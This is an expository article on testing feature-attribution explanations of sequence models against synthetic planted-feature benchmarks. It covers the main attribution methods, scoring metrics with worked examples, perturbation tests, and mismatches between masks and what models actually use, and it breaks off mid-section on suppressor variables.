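# Testing explanations of sequence models against planted features

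## Explanations of sequence models and why they are hard to check

An explanation method tries to identify which parts of an input, or which rule, led a machine-learning model to its output. Developers use these methods to debug models, and people who must act on a prediction, such as doctors, use them to decide whether to trust it. The methods can be wrong, and for most models nobody has an independent record of the true cause to check them against. Researchers therefore build test cases by planting a known cause, training a model on it, and checking whether the method finds it.

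Suppose a classifier reads 50 successive readings from a vibration sensor on a pump and outputs "fault". An explanation method gives each reading a score, called its attribution, which should measure how much that reading mattered to the output. Plotted in order, the attributions form a saliency map, which in this case is bright at steps 10 to 15 and dark elsewhere. An engineer finds a small bump in the record at those steps and accepts the explanation. But the classifier may have reacted to a slow drift over the last 20 steps, or to the average level of the whole record, and the engineer can't tell from the bump whether the map is right.

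### Models that read ordered input

The pump classifier is a sequence model, a model whose input is an ordered series, such as sensor readings, words, or log entries. It could belong to any of three families.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines the new input with the hidden state, a vector from the previous step that summarizes the earlier inputs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, has gates that multiply signals to control what the summary keeps.

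A temporal convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) describes a generic version in which the output at each step depends only on that step and earlier ones. Each layer spaces out the inputs to its filters more widely than the layer below, so the span of steps the network covers grows exponentially with depth. Five layers of three-input filters, with spacings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, cover 63 steps, which is enough for the pump record.

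The transformer, the design behind today's language models, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. It compares positions with one another directly and gives each position a new representation, a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model computes the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ from the positions' current representations, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Each layer runs several of these attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Information from step 10 can reach step 50 in one layer, whereas a recurrent network takes 40 updates to carry it there.

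### What the standard methods compute

Write $x_i$ for the input at position $i$ and $S(x)$ for the model's score for the class in question. The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman drew saliency maps for image classifiers this way in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), at the price of one backward pass through the network per map. Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slope itself jumps about between inputs that look identical to a person, so they averaged the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

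$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

An input's gradient, however, differs from its contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. An investor can use the gradients, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000, and the second for 10,000. Gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$, gives these contributions.

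It does so because the model is linear. Neural networks are not, and their outputs often flatten out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (all zeros, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

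$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called completeness.

DeepLIFT pursues the same aim in a single backward pass. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run the network once on the real input and once on a reference input. They then replace the derivative at each nonlinearity with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input between the two runs, $\Delta\text{output}/\Delta\text{input}$. These ratios chain backward to the input, much as derivatives do. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT fails on LSTMs, a type of sequence model whose gates multiply signals together, and does not satisfy completeness there.

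Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. The method adds the inputs one by one, notes how much the output moves when input $i$ joins, and averages over all orders of joining. With $F$ the set of inputs and $f_A$ the model's output when only the inputs in $A$ are present,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{A\cup\{i\}}-f_A\bigr]$$

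Fifty readings have about $10^{15}$ subsets, so in practice the computation relies on sampling or approximation. A model also needs some value in place of an absent input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average the model's output over the values the absent inputs might take, given the inputs that are present, and call the result SHAP.

Occlusion is more direct. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of a picture with a grey square and watched the classifier's output. For a sensor record the equivalent score is $S(x)-S(x_{[x_i=0]})$, the drop when one reading goes to zero. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model $g$ to those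 outputs, usually a linear one with few terms:

$$\arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal L(S,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the error of the imitation, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Occlusion and LIME are black-box tools because they need only inputs and outputs. Gradients, DeepLIFT and attention weights are white-box tools because they need access to the model's internals.

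Attention weights require no extra computation, because a transformer already produces them. Vaswani and colleagues thought they might make models easier to interpret. A large weight from step 50 to step 12 means the vector at step 12 made up a large share of one average, in one head of one layer. The weight is not specific to the class "fault" and does not reflect what later layers do with the average. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain the output at all.

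The other methods give different results even on $S=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, a function of two readings that Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate saturation. Both readings equal 1 and both baselines are 0, so either reading alone would bring the output to 1.

| Method | Question about a reading | Score for each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this reading changes very slightly? | 0 |
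| SmoothGrad | The same, on average over slightly noisy copies | about 0, if the noise is small |
| Gradient times input | What would this reading contribute if the present slope held all the way down to zero? | 0 |
| Occlusion | How far does the output fall if this reading alone goes to the baseline? | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | What share of the change is due to this reading as all readings rise together from the baseline? | 1/2 |
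| DeepLIFT | What share of the difference from the reference flows back to this reading? | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | How much does this reading add, on average over all orders of adding? | 1/2 |
| LIME | What is its coefficient in a simple imitation of the model near this input? | between 0 and 1/2, depending on the weights |

The zeros are correct for what each method measures, but they are a poor guide to where the evidence was. If any one of steps 10 to 15 is enough for the pump classifier, occluding one step at a time could give all six steps scores of zero, while occluding them together would reveal their effect. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and one-at-a-time occlusion give the same scores on a linear model. On any other model, none of them correctly predicts the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, because one number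 per input cannot represent interactions.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The engineer judged the pump map by whether it made sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this property plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. An explanation can have either property without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

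Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking annotators to mark the important words in advance does not help, because they would mark the words a model ought to use, and a model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to spot the errors and would perform better, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

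Inspecting an explanation of an image model at least seems informative, because a person can see whether the map highlights the dog or the lawn. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) points out that records with many channels are harder to judge by eye. Its test records have 50 channels over 50 steps, and nobody has an intuition about which of those 2,500 values should matter. Language models raise the opposite difficulty because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences may make these explanations less faithful.

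Strict faithfulness is an unrealistic standard. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses some detail, and a critic who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

### Why natural data leave the question open

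Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* why ordinary data can't show whether an explanation is correct either. Suppose a model learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some from a general hospital and some from a cancer center that puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Images with the timestamp are more likely to show cancer, so the model may have learned to rely on it. If the saliency map leaves the corner dark, either the model ignored the timestamp or the method failed to detect that the model used it. Someone who already suspects the timestamp can compare images with and without it. But people use attribution methods to find cues that nobody suspected, and they have no known answers to check those against.

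A common substitute is the perturbation test, which changes the inputs that the map ranks highest and measures the effect on the output. Zhou and colleagues object that this fails when two inputs can stand in for each other, as in the two-reading function above. Whichever reading is changed first looks useless, because the other keeps the output high. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a record with pieces missing may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished the side effects of altering the input from faults in the model or the attribution method.

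Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have. Axioms can rule out a method, but they don't settle some real disagreements between methods. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and they characterize it by other sets of axioms. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that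 rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

Researchers can check explanations of a model if they already know what its predictions depend on. Ribeiro and colleagues did this on a small scale when they introduced LIME. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, read the words off the models, and found that LIME recovered over 90 percent of them. This method works only for models simple enough to read. In a second experiment, they arranged the data instead, training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf and behind no husky. The classifier learned to detect snow. Of 27 people who saw its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterward.

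A planted-feature test makes the second approach systematic. For the pump, the experimenter generates records of pure noise, adds a bump at steps 10 to 15 of half of them, labels those "fault", and trains a classifier. Nothing else in the data distinguishes the two classes, so a classifier that does well on new records has to be using those steps. A ground-truth mask marks the six steps as inside the planted feature and the other 44 as outside, and the experimenter scores the saliency map against the mask without relying on intuition. The planted feature can also be a word in a review, a passage in a prompt, or a rule that the experimenter trains into a language model. The test works without agreement on what an attribution should measure. As Zhou and colleagues note, LIME and SHAP define it differently, but either would be a bad explanation if it highlighted inputs that the model ignores.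 The test does require the model to depend on the planted feature, and a model can reach the right answer in a way its builder did not expect.

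## Building and scoring a planted-signal test for time series

Building the pump test takes only a few lines of code. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, construct each record as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{n}+\mathbf{f}$$

Here $\mathbf{n}$ is the background signal, such as random noise, and $\mathbf{f}$ is the planted feature, which follows a pattern inside a short window and is zero elsewhere. The code that picks the window also stores it as the ground-truth mask. The experimenter trains a classifier, confirms that it does well on records generated from a different random seed, and scores the saliency maps for those records against their masks.

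Where the pattern is planted, and in which classes, affects what the test can detect. If the bump always sits at steps 10 to 15, a map that highlights those steps in every record gets a perfect score even if it ignores the model. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, mention the same problem with photographs, where a guess at the center of the picture often lands on the object. Baer and colleagues avoid this by placing the window at random in each record, which also stops the classifier from using position as a cue. In the pump test, healthy records contain no bump, so their masks are empty and a map for the prediction "no fault" can't be scored. Planting a different pattern in each class gives every record a non-empty mask.

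Research groups used to write this code from scratch for each study. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) now provides it. Of the seven related packages Baer compares it with, none both generates time series and scores maps against planted locations. The user chooses a background for each class (such as Gaussian noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle) and a feature to add to it (such as a peak, a trough or a pulse), and the package returns the records with their masks. In Baer's example, records of 100 steps contain either a smooth pulse or a burst of oscillation, each lasting 30 steps at a random position. In records with several channels, each channel can have its own background and feature.

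Baer warns that a generator can leave unintended differences between the classes. Standardizing the records could introduce one. Suppose the classes differ in the height of a level shift that covers 40 percent of each record, over noise with a standard deviation of 1. A shift of height 2 raises the standard deviation of the whole record to 1.4, and a shift of height 1 raises it to 1.11. If the code then rescales each record to unit variance, the noise outside the shift shrinks by 29 percent in the first class and 10 percent in the second, so a model could tell the classes apart without using the planted steps.

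### The 70 datasets of Ismail and colleagues

Ismail and colleagues built the first systematic benchmark of this kind for series with many channels. In each record of 50 channels by 50 steps, the background comes from one of seven processes:

- Gaussian noise, $X_t=\varepsilon_t$
- an autoregressive series, $X_t=0.9\,X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, in which each value stays close to the one before
- a continuous-time version of the autoregressive series
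- a sine wave with noise, $X(t)=\sin(2\pi f t)+\varepsilon_t$, with $f=2$
- a "pseudo-periodic" wave, whose amplitude and frequency vary at random
- a nonlinear autoregressive moving average (NARMA), in which each value depends on products of earlier ones
- a mixture of Gaussian processes, which are random curves with a chosen degree of smoothness

The planted feature is a constant, usually 1, that the generator adds to a block of values in the positive class and subtracts from the block in the negative class. The layouts differ in the block's position.

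| Layout | Planted positions | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle box | A block of neighboring channels and steps in the center | Over 35%, or under 10% in the small version |
| Moving box | The same block, in a different place in each record | Over 35%, or under 10% in the small version |
| Rare time | Most channels, during a few steps | Under 5% |
| Rare feature | A few channels, during most steps | Under 5% |
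| Positional, time | A block whose time window identifies the class, while its channels vary | Not stated |
| Positional, feature | A block whose channels identify the class, while its timing varies | Not stated |

The two boxes come in two sizes each, and the two rare layouts each have a fixed and a moving version. With the two positional layouts, that makes ten, and combining each with seven backgrounds gives 70 datasets. The rare layouts imitate anomalies, such as a brief disturbance across a whole plant or one faulty sensor. In the positional layouts, the sign of the constant doesn't matter, and the model has to learn where the block is. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) reuses the design with six of the backgrounds, in one-channel and 50-channel versions, for a total of 120 datasets.

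The choice of background changes how visible the box is. In Gaussian noise, a shift of 1 equals one standard deviation. The autoregressive series has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the same shift is less than half as large relative to the background. The size of the box affects how much of it a classifier needs. A box over 35 percent of the record contains at least 875 raised or lowered values, and in Gaussian noise the average of any ten of them has the right sign more than 999 times in 1,000. A classifier could therefore be almost perfect while using only a small part of the box. Ismail and colleagues recognized that a model may not need every informative value, and they made the small boxes to reduce this redundancy.

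### Shapes, trends and quiet stretches

Adding a constant to a block tests whether a method can find a change in level, but an engineer or a cardiologist usually looks for a shape. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets with more varied causes, each with a NARMA background, four classes and 6,100 records.

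In FreqShapes, a single channel of 50 steps has spikes that point up or down and recur every 10 or every 17 steps. Each combination of direction and interval is a class, and the mask covers the spikes. In SeqComb-UV, a single channel of 200 steps has two separate trends of 10 to 20 steps. Two rising trends make one class, two falling trends another, and one of each a third, so a model has to detect both trends. The fourth class has no trend. SeqComb-MV scatters the same trends over four channels, and the explanation has to identify the right channel as well as the right time. LowVar replaces a stretch of the background in one of two channels with quieter noise, centered on 1.5 or −1.5. The class depends on the channel and the sign of the center. Queen and colleagues designed LowVar so that a simple detector of sudden changes could not find the answer.

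These sets are still in common use. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports results on all four, and *TimeSliver* (2026) on SeqComb and LowVar. *TimeSliver* also uses FreqSum, a design from 2023 in which two of six channels each contain a 100-step burst of a faster sine wave. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold, so neither burst alone determines the class. Square waves in some of the other channels are distractions.

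*ShapeX* (2025) objects that datasets such as FreqShapes plant segments with much larger values than their surroundings. It says they therefore mainly test whether a method can highlight extreme values, as an anomaly detector would, whereas classes in real data often differ in the pattern itself. The objection has force, because a method that ignored the model and returned the size of each input value could score well on spikes. Including this method as a baseline would show how much of a score can be explained by value size alone. The objection applies less to LowVar, where the planted segment varies less than the background, although its mean is still shifted.

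*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) uses records with 12 channels in four groups and 100 time steps in five segments. One or two combinations of group and segment determine the target. To make the task harder, one setting adds misleading patterns to other combinations. These patterns are correlated with the true cause but have no effect on the target.

### Planting a cause in a forecasting task

All of these tests use classifiers. A forecaster outputs a whole stretch of future values, and much of any forecast comes from the general level of the series and its daily cycle, not from a particular event. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built a benchmark that separates the two. The model sees 96 steps of four channels and predicts the next 24. For channel $c$, the past $X$ and the future $Y$ are

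$$X_{t,c}=a_c+s_c\left[\phi_c(t+\theta)+\beta_c(t)+z_c\,r_c(t)+\varepsilon_{t,c}\right]$$

$$Y_{t,c}=a_c+s_c\left[\phi_c(t+96+\theta)+z_c\,g_c(t)+\varepsilon'_{t,c}\right]$$

The level $a_c$, the scale $s_c$ and the cycle $\phi_c$, which repeats every 24 steps from a starting phase $\theta$, appear in both equations. The background wave $\beta_c$ appears only in the past and doesn't affect the future, so a good explanation should leave it out. The planted event is $r_c$, and $g_c$ is its effect on the future. A coin flip $z_c$ determines whether a channel has an event, and the mask marks the event's steps in the channels that do. Zheng and colleagues subtract the average from every added shape so that the mean of the past window doesn't reveal whether an event occurred.

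The event takes one of three forms. "Pulse" is a bump of 6 steps, and "trend" is a ramp of 24. "Decoy" adds a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same channel. The copy also helps predict the future, but less well than the original, and the mask excludes it. In the last two forms, the mask may not match the steps a model uses. In the trend records, the mask covers all 24 steps, but the future depends only on how far the ramp rose, which a model could compute from the two ends. In the decoy records, if a model uses the copy, a faithful map will look wrong because it marks steps outside the mask.

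### Scoring a map against the mask

Consider a record of ten steps with a planted feature at steps 4 to 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | **5** | **6** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | **6** | **5** | **1.5** | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The map is mostly right. The two highest values are on planted steps, but steps 7 and 3 outrank step 6.

To compute precision and recall, we choose a threshold and mark every step whose attribution is at or above it. Precision is the share of marked steps that are planted, and recall is the share of planted steps that are marked. A threshold of 2 marks steps 3, 4, 5 and 7. Two of these four steps are planted, so precision is 0.5. There are three planted steps in total, so recall is 0.67. Ismail and colleagues weight each step by its attribution in both measures, because a few positions often have much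 larger values than the rest. Weighted precision is then $11/16=0.69$ and weighted recall is $11/12.5=0.88$.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. One way to estimate it is average precision, which lowers the threshold past one time step at a time and averages the precisions recorded whenever a planted step is included. Here the planted steps rank 1, 2 and 5, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.87. Baer and colleagues instead use the trapezoidal rule, which joins the same points with straight lines and gives 0.85 here, so results from different code can differ slightly.

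AUP and AUR are the areas under the precision curve and the recall curve taken separately. Queen and colleagues scale attributions to lie between 0 and 1, mark all positions at or above a threshold $\tau$, and integrate over the threshold:

$$\text{AUP}=\int_0^1 \text{Precision}(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad \text{AUR}=\int_0^1 \text{Recall}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Dividing the example's attributions by 6 gives an AUP of 0.77 and an AUR of 0.69. The AUR is the average scaled attribution over the planted steps, $(1+0.83+0.25)/3$, so it depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order. A useless map with a 1 at every position therefore gets a perfect AUR. Ismail and colleagues use the same two names for areas over a different axis, the percentage of total attribution masked, so the numbers from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

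Arras and colleagues introduced two further scores for images, which carry over to time series unchanged. With $R_i$ the attribution at position $i$, $G$ the set of planted positions, and $T$ the $|G|$ positions with the highest attributions,

$$\text{Mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}R_i}{\sum_i R_i},\qquad \text{Rank accuracy}=\frac{|T\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that falls on planted positions, here $12.5/20=0.625$. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top three steps that are planted, using three because three steps are planted. The top three are steps 4, 5 and 7, and two of them are planted, so the score is 2/3. A map passes the pointing game if its single highest attribution is on a planted position. This map passes because its highest attribution is on step 4, which is planted.

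*GroupSegment-SHAP* uses intersection over union, the number of positions in both the marked set and the mask divided by the number in either. For the top three steps, the score is 2/4. Arras and colleagues avoided this measure because it gives a higher score to a map that covers the whole object, although a model might rely on only part of it. Their two scores require only that most of the attribution, or most of the top-ranked positions, fall inside the mask.

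Negative attributions are a practical problem for mass accuracy because the score depends on how they are treated. If step 7 had −3 instead of 3, the score would be 0.89 with the signs kept, 0.74 with negative values set to zero, and 0.625 with absolute values. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to turn raw attributions into a positive map. They tried ten ways and reported the best one for each attribution method and score, which somewhat favors the methods.

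### Reading a score against the planted share

The example has three planted steps out of ten, a share of 0.3. A map with no information does better on some scores than on others.

| Score | Example | Map with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.625 | 0.30 (equal attribution everywhere) |
| Rank accuracy | 0.67 | 0.30 on average (random order) |
| Pointing game | pass | passes 30% of the time (random order) |
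| Average precision | 0.87 | 0.45 on average (random order) |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.50 on average (random order) |
| AUR | 0.69 | about 0.50 (uniform random values) |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen planted step outranks a randomly chosen unplanted one. It is the only ranking score here whose chance level doesn't depend on what the experimenter plants. The other scores mean little without the share of the record that is planted. For mass accuracy, the chance level is what an even map gets. A score of 0.625 is less than twice that level when the planted box covers 35 percent of a record, but more than twelve times that level on a rare-time dataset with a planted share under 5 percent.

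Baer and colleagues correct the AUPRC for this. With $\pi$ the planted share,

$$\text{AUPRC}'=\frac{\text{AUPRC}-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

so that 0 is the chance level, 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than chance. The example gets $(0.87-0.3)/0.7=0.81$. The correction is slightly generous for short records, where a random order has a fair chance of putting a planted step near the top. Over all orders of ten steps with three planted, average precision is 0.45 and not 0.3. With 30 planted steps out of 150 it is 0.22, close to the share of 0.2.

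The share of planted positions can also change within one benchmark. The trends fill 10 to 20 percent of the record in SeqComb-UV but 2.5 to 5 percent in SeqComb-MV, which has four times as many positions, so a lower AUPRC on SeqComb-MV need not mean a worse map. Ismail and colleagues also compute precision and recall for time steps alone, counting a step as informative if any channel is planted there. A box of 15 channels by 15 steps covers 9 percent of the positions but 30 percent of the steps, so the two scores have different chance levels.

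The results of Zheng and colleagues include random maps, which show the same effect. Random attributions get an AUP of 0.03 on the pulse records, where the signal occupies about 3 percent of the positions, and 0.13 on the trend records, where it occupies about 12.5 percent. Their AUR is 0.50 in both cases. On the trend records, this is higher than the AUR of every real explanation method in the comparison, the best of which reaches 0.375. Readers could not see this from a table of AUR values without a random row.

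### Perturbation tests

Baer and colleagues also run a perturbation test, the usual substitute when data have no mask, and summarize it with the degradation score. For one copy of the record, they replace the steps with the highest attributions first, one at a time, and after each replacement they note the model's probability for the class. For a second copy they start with the lowest attributions. The score is the average gap between the two curves over $m$ replacements:

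$$DS=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{lowest first}}-p_i^{\text{highest first}}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives the ten-step record a probability of 0.95. Replacing steps 4, 5 and 7 in turn lowers it to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, while replacing steps 2, 10 and 1 leaves it at 0.95. The gaps between the two sequences are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.65, and the degradation score is their mean, 0.55. A score of zero means that the order made no difference, and a negative score means that the steps with low attributions mattered more.

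The weak point is the replacement value, often zero. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered record may resemble nothing in the training data, and Arras and colleagues make the same criticism of image tests. Queen and colleagues consider the problem more serious for time series, because replacing values changes the shape of the curve, and models often use that shape. One remedy is to remove the top-ranked inputs from all the data and train a new model, but Arras and colleagues point out that the test then measures a different model from the one that needs explaining.

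Because Ismail and colleagues use synthetic data, they know the process that generated the background and can fill the masked positions with fresh draws from it. They mask enough positions to cover a set share of the total attribution, rather than a fixed number of positions. At 80 percent, the ten-step example loses steps 3, 4, 5 and 7. They argue that the fresh draws keep the altered records within the original distribution. The draws come closer to it than zeros do, but masking can leave a record with half a box or no box. The generator never produces such records, so a model trained only on complete boxes has not seen them.

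Even with this replacement, the perturbation test was poor at showing which methods had found the planted positions. Ismail and colleagues found that the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall.

### Where the two kinds of score disagree

Baer and colleagues examined the conflict directly, with simpler data. They planted one of four patterns in 150 steps of Gaussian noise: a level shift, a smooth pulse, a sine wave with a period of 10 steps, or a straight upward trend. In each dataset, both classes contain the same pattern and differ only in its height or length. In the height datasets, the pattern lasts 60 steps and has an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the length datasets, its amplitude is 2 and it lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. The four patterns and two contrasts make eight datasets, each with 1,000 training records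 and 300 test records.

They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Test accuracy was at least 0.9 in every case except InceptionTime on the height contrast with pulses, where it was 0.72. They computed attribution maps for every test record using gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and scored the maps with both the corrected AUPRC and the degradation score. For the degradation score, they replaced time steps with either zeros or noise.

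Maps for class 1, which had the taller or longer pattern, did better on the corrected AUPRC in seven of the eight datasets, but maps for class 0 did better on the degradation score in six of the eight. Someone who ran only the perturbation test would usually have concluded that the explanations were better for the class where they located the pattern less well. Within each class, the rank correlation between the two scores across records was also weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29.

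The corrected AUPRC and the degradation score sometimes ranked the two classes in opposite order. For ResNet on the height contrast with sine waves, occlusion had a corrected AUPRC of 0.31 in class 0 and 0.68 in class 1, but its degradation scores with zeros as the replacement were 0.56 and 0.23. For integrated gradients on the same network and data, the degradation score was 0.78 in class 0 and close to zero in class 1, although the maps for class 1 were more accurate.

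In the detailed results, ResNet accounts for most of the reversal. For InceptionTime, the degradation score averaged over methods and replacements is higher for class 1 in five of the eight datasets, in line with the planted locations. The reversal with ResNet may occur because a two-class network must assign even a badly damaged record to one of its classes. If ResNet tends to classify damaged records as class 1, then damaging a class 0 record changes the prediction and damaging a class 1 record does not, however good the map is. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

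The planted-location score has its own bias, because the mask may not match the steps the classifier uses. In the length datasets, a 30-step wave is evidence for class 0 partly because it stops after 30 steps, but the quiet steps that follow lie outside the mask. For level shifts, the mask covers the whole window, while Baer and colleagues suggest that attributions concentrate on the edges, where the level changes. On the length contrast with level shifts, the maps for class 1 scored close to chance overall, and integrated gradients scored below chance on both networks. If the classifier needs only the edges, a map that concentrates on them may be accurate. Because the mask marks what the experimenter planted, a low score can result from either a faulty map or a model that used only part of the feature.

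## Making sure the model uses the planted feature

A mask marks the feature the experimenter planted, but the model may have learned to use other inputs. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth: the inputs that determine the label in the data, and the inputs that influence the model's prediction, even if they are spurious cues. If the model relies on inputs outside the mask, a faithful explanation gets a low score, while an explanation that merely matches the experimenter's expectations gets a high one.

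Researchers usually infer from high accuracy that the model uses the planted feature, but this inference can fail in several ways.

### Where the mask and the model differ

A model may need only part of the planted feature to predict the label, as with the large boxes of Ismail and colleagues. This problem is well known from graph neural networks, which take nodes and links as input instead of a sequence. A common test plants a "house", a square of nodes with a triangle on top, and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. Himmelhuber (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that for several types of node the square or the triangle alone predicts the label almost as well as the whole house. If a model uses only the triangle, a faithful map has high precision but low recall, even though the explanation method has made no error.

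The planted feature may also duplicate something already in the data. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal, and they took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these pictures and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. It is therefore unclear whether a map of that model should highlight the background or the animal.

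Information can also leak out of the planted region. In the same pictures, cutting out the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, so a model can still identify the animal from the background. Removing one known leak doesn't prove that the rest of the data is clean, as *TRACTA* (2026), a benchmark of movement records, acknowledges about its own design. For example, in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) reweighted the training data of text classifiers so that single words no longer predicted the label. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed much of the original bias. Serrano attributes this to bias in higher-order features, such as combinations of words, which the reweighting had made worse.

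Finally, a model can use the absence of a pattern. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a graph network that people can read as a set of decision trees. When trained to tell houses from cycles, it learned to recognize houses and classified everything else as a cycle. A constant term in the output layer made "cycle" the default answer, so nothing in a cycle graph was evidence for it. An explanation method that doesn't highlight the planted cycle is right about this model, but would be scored as wrong against the mask.

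### Suppressor variables

An input can improve a model's predictions even though it has no association with the label. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example with a label $z$ that is either 1 or −1 and a disturbance $\eta$:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

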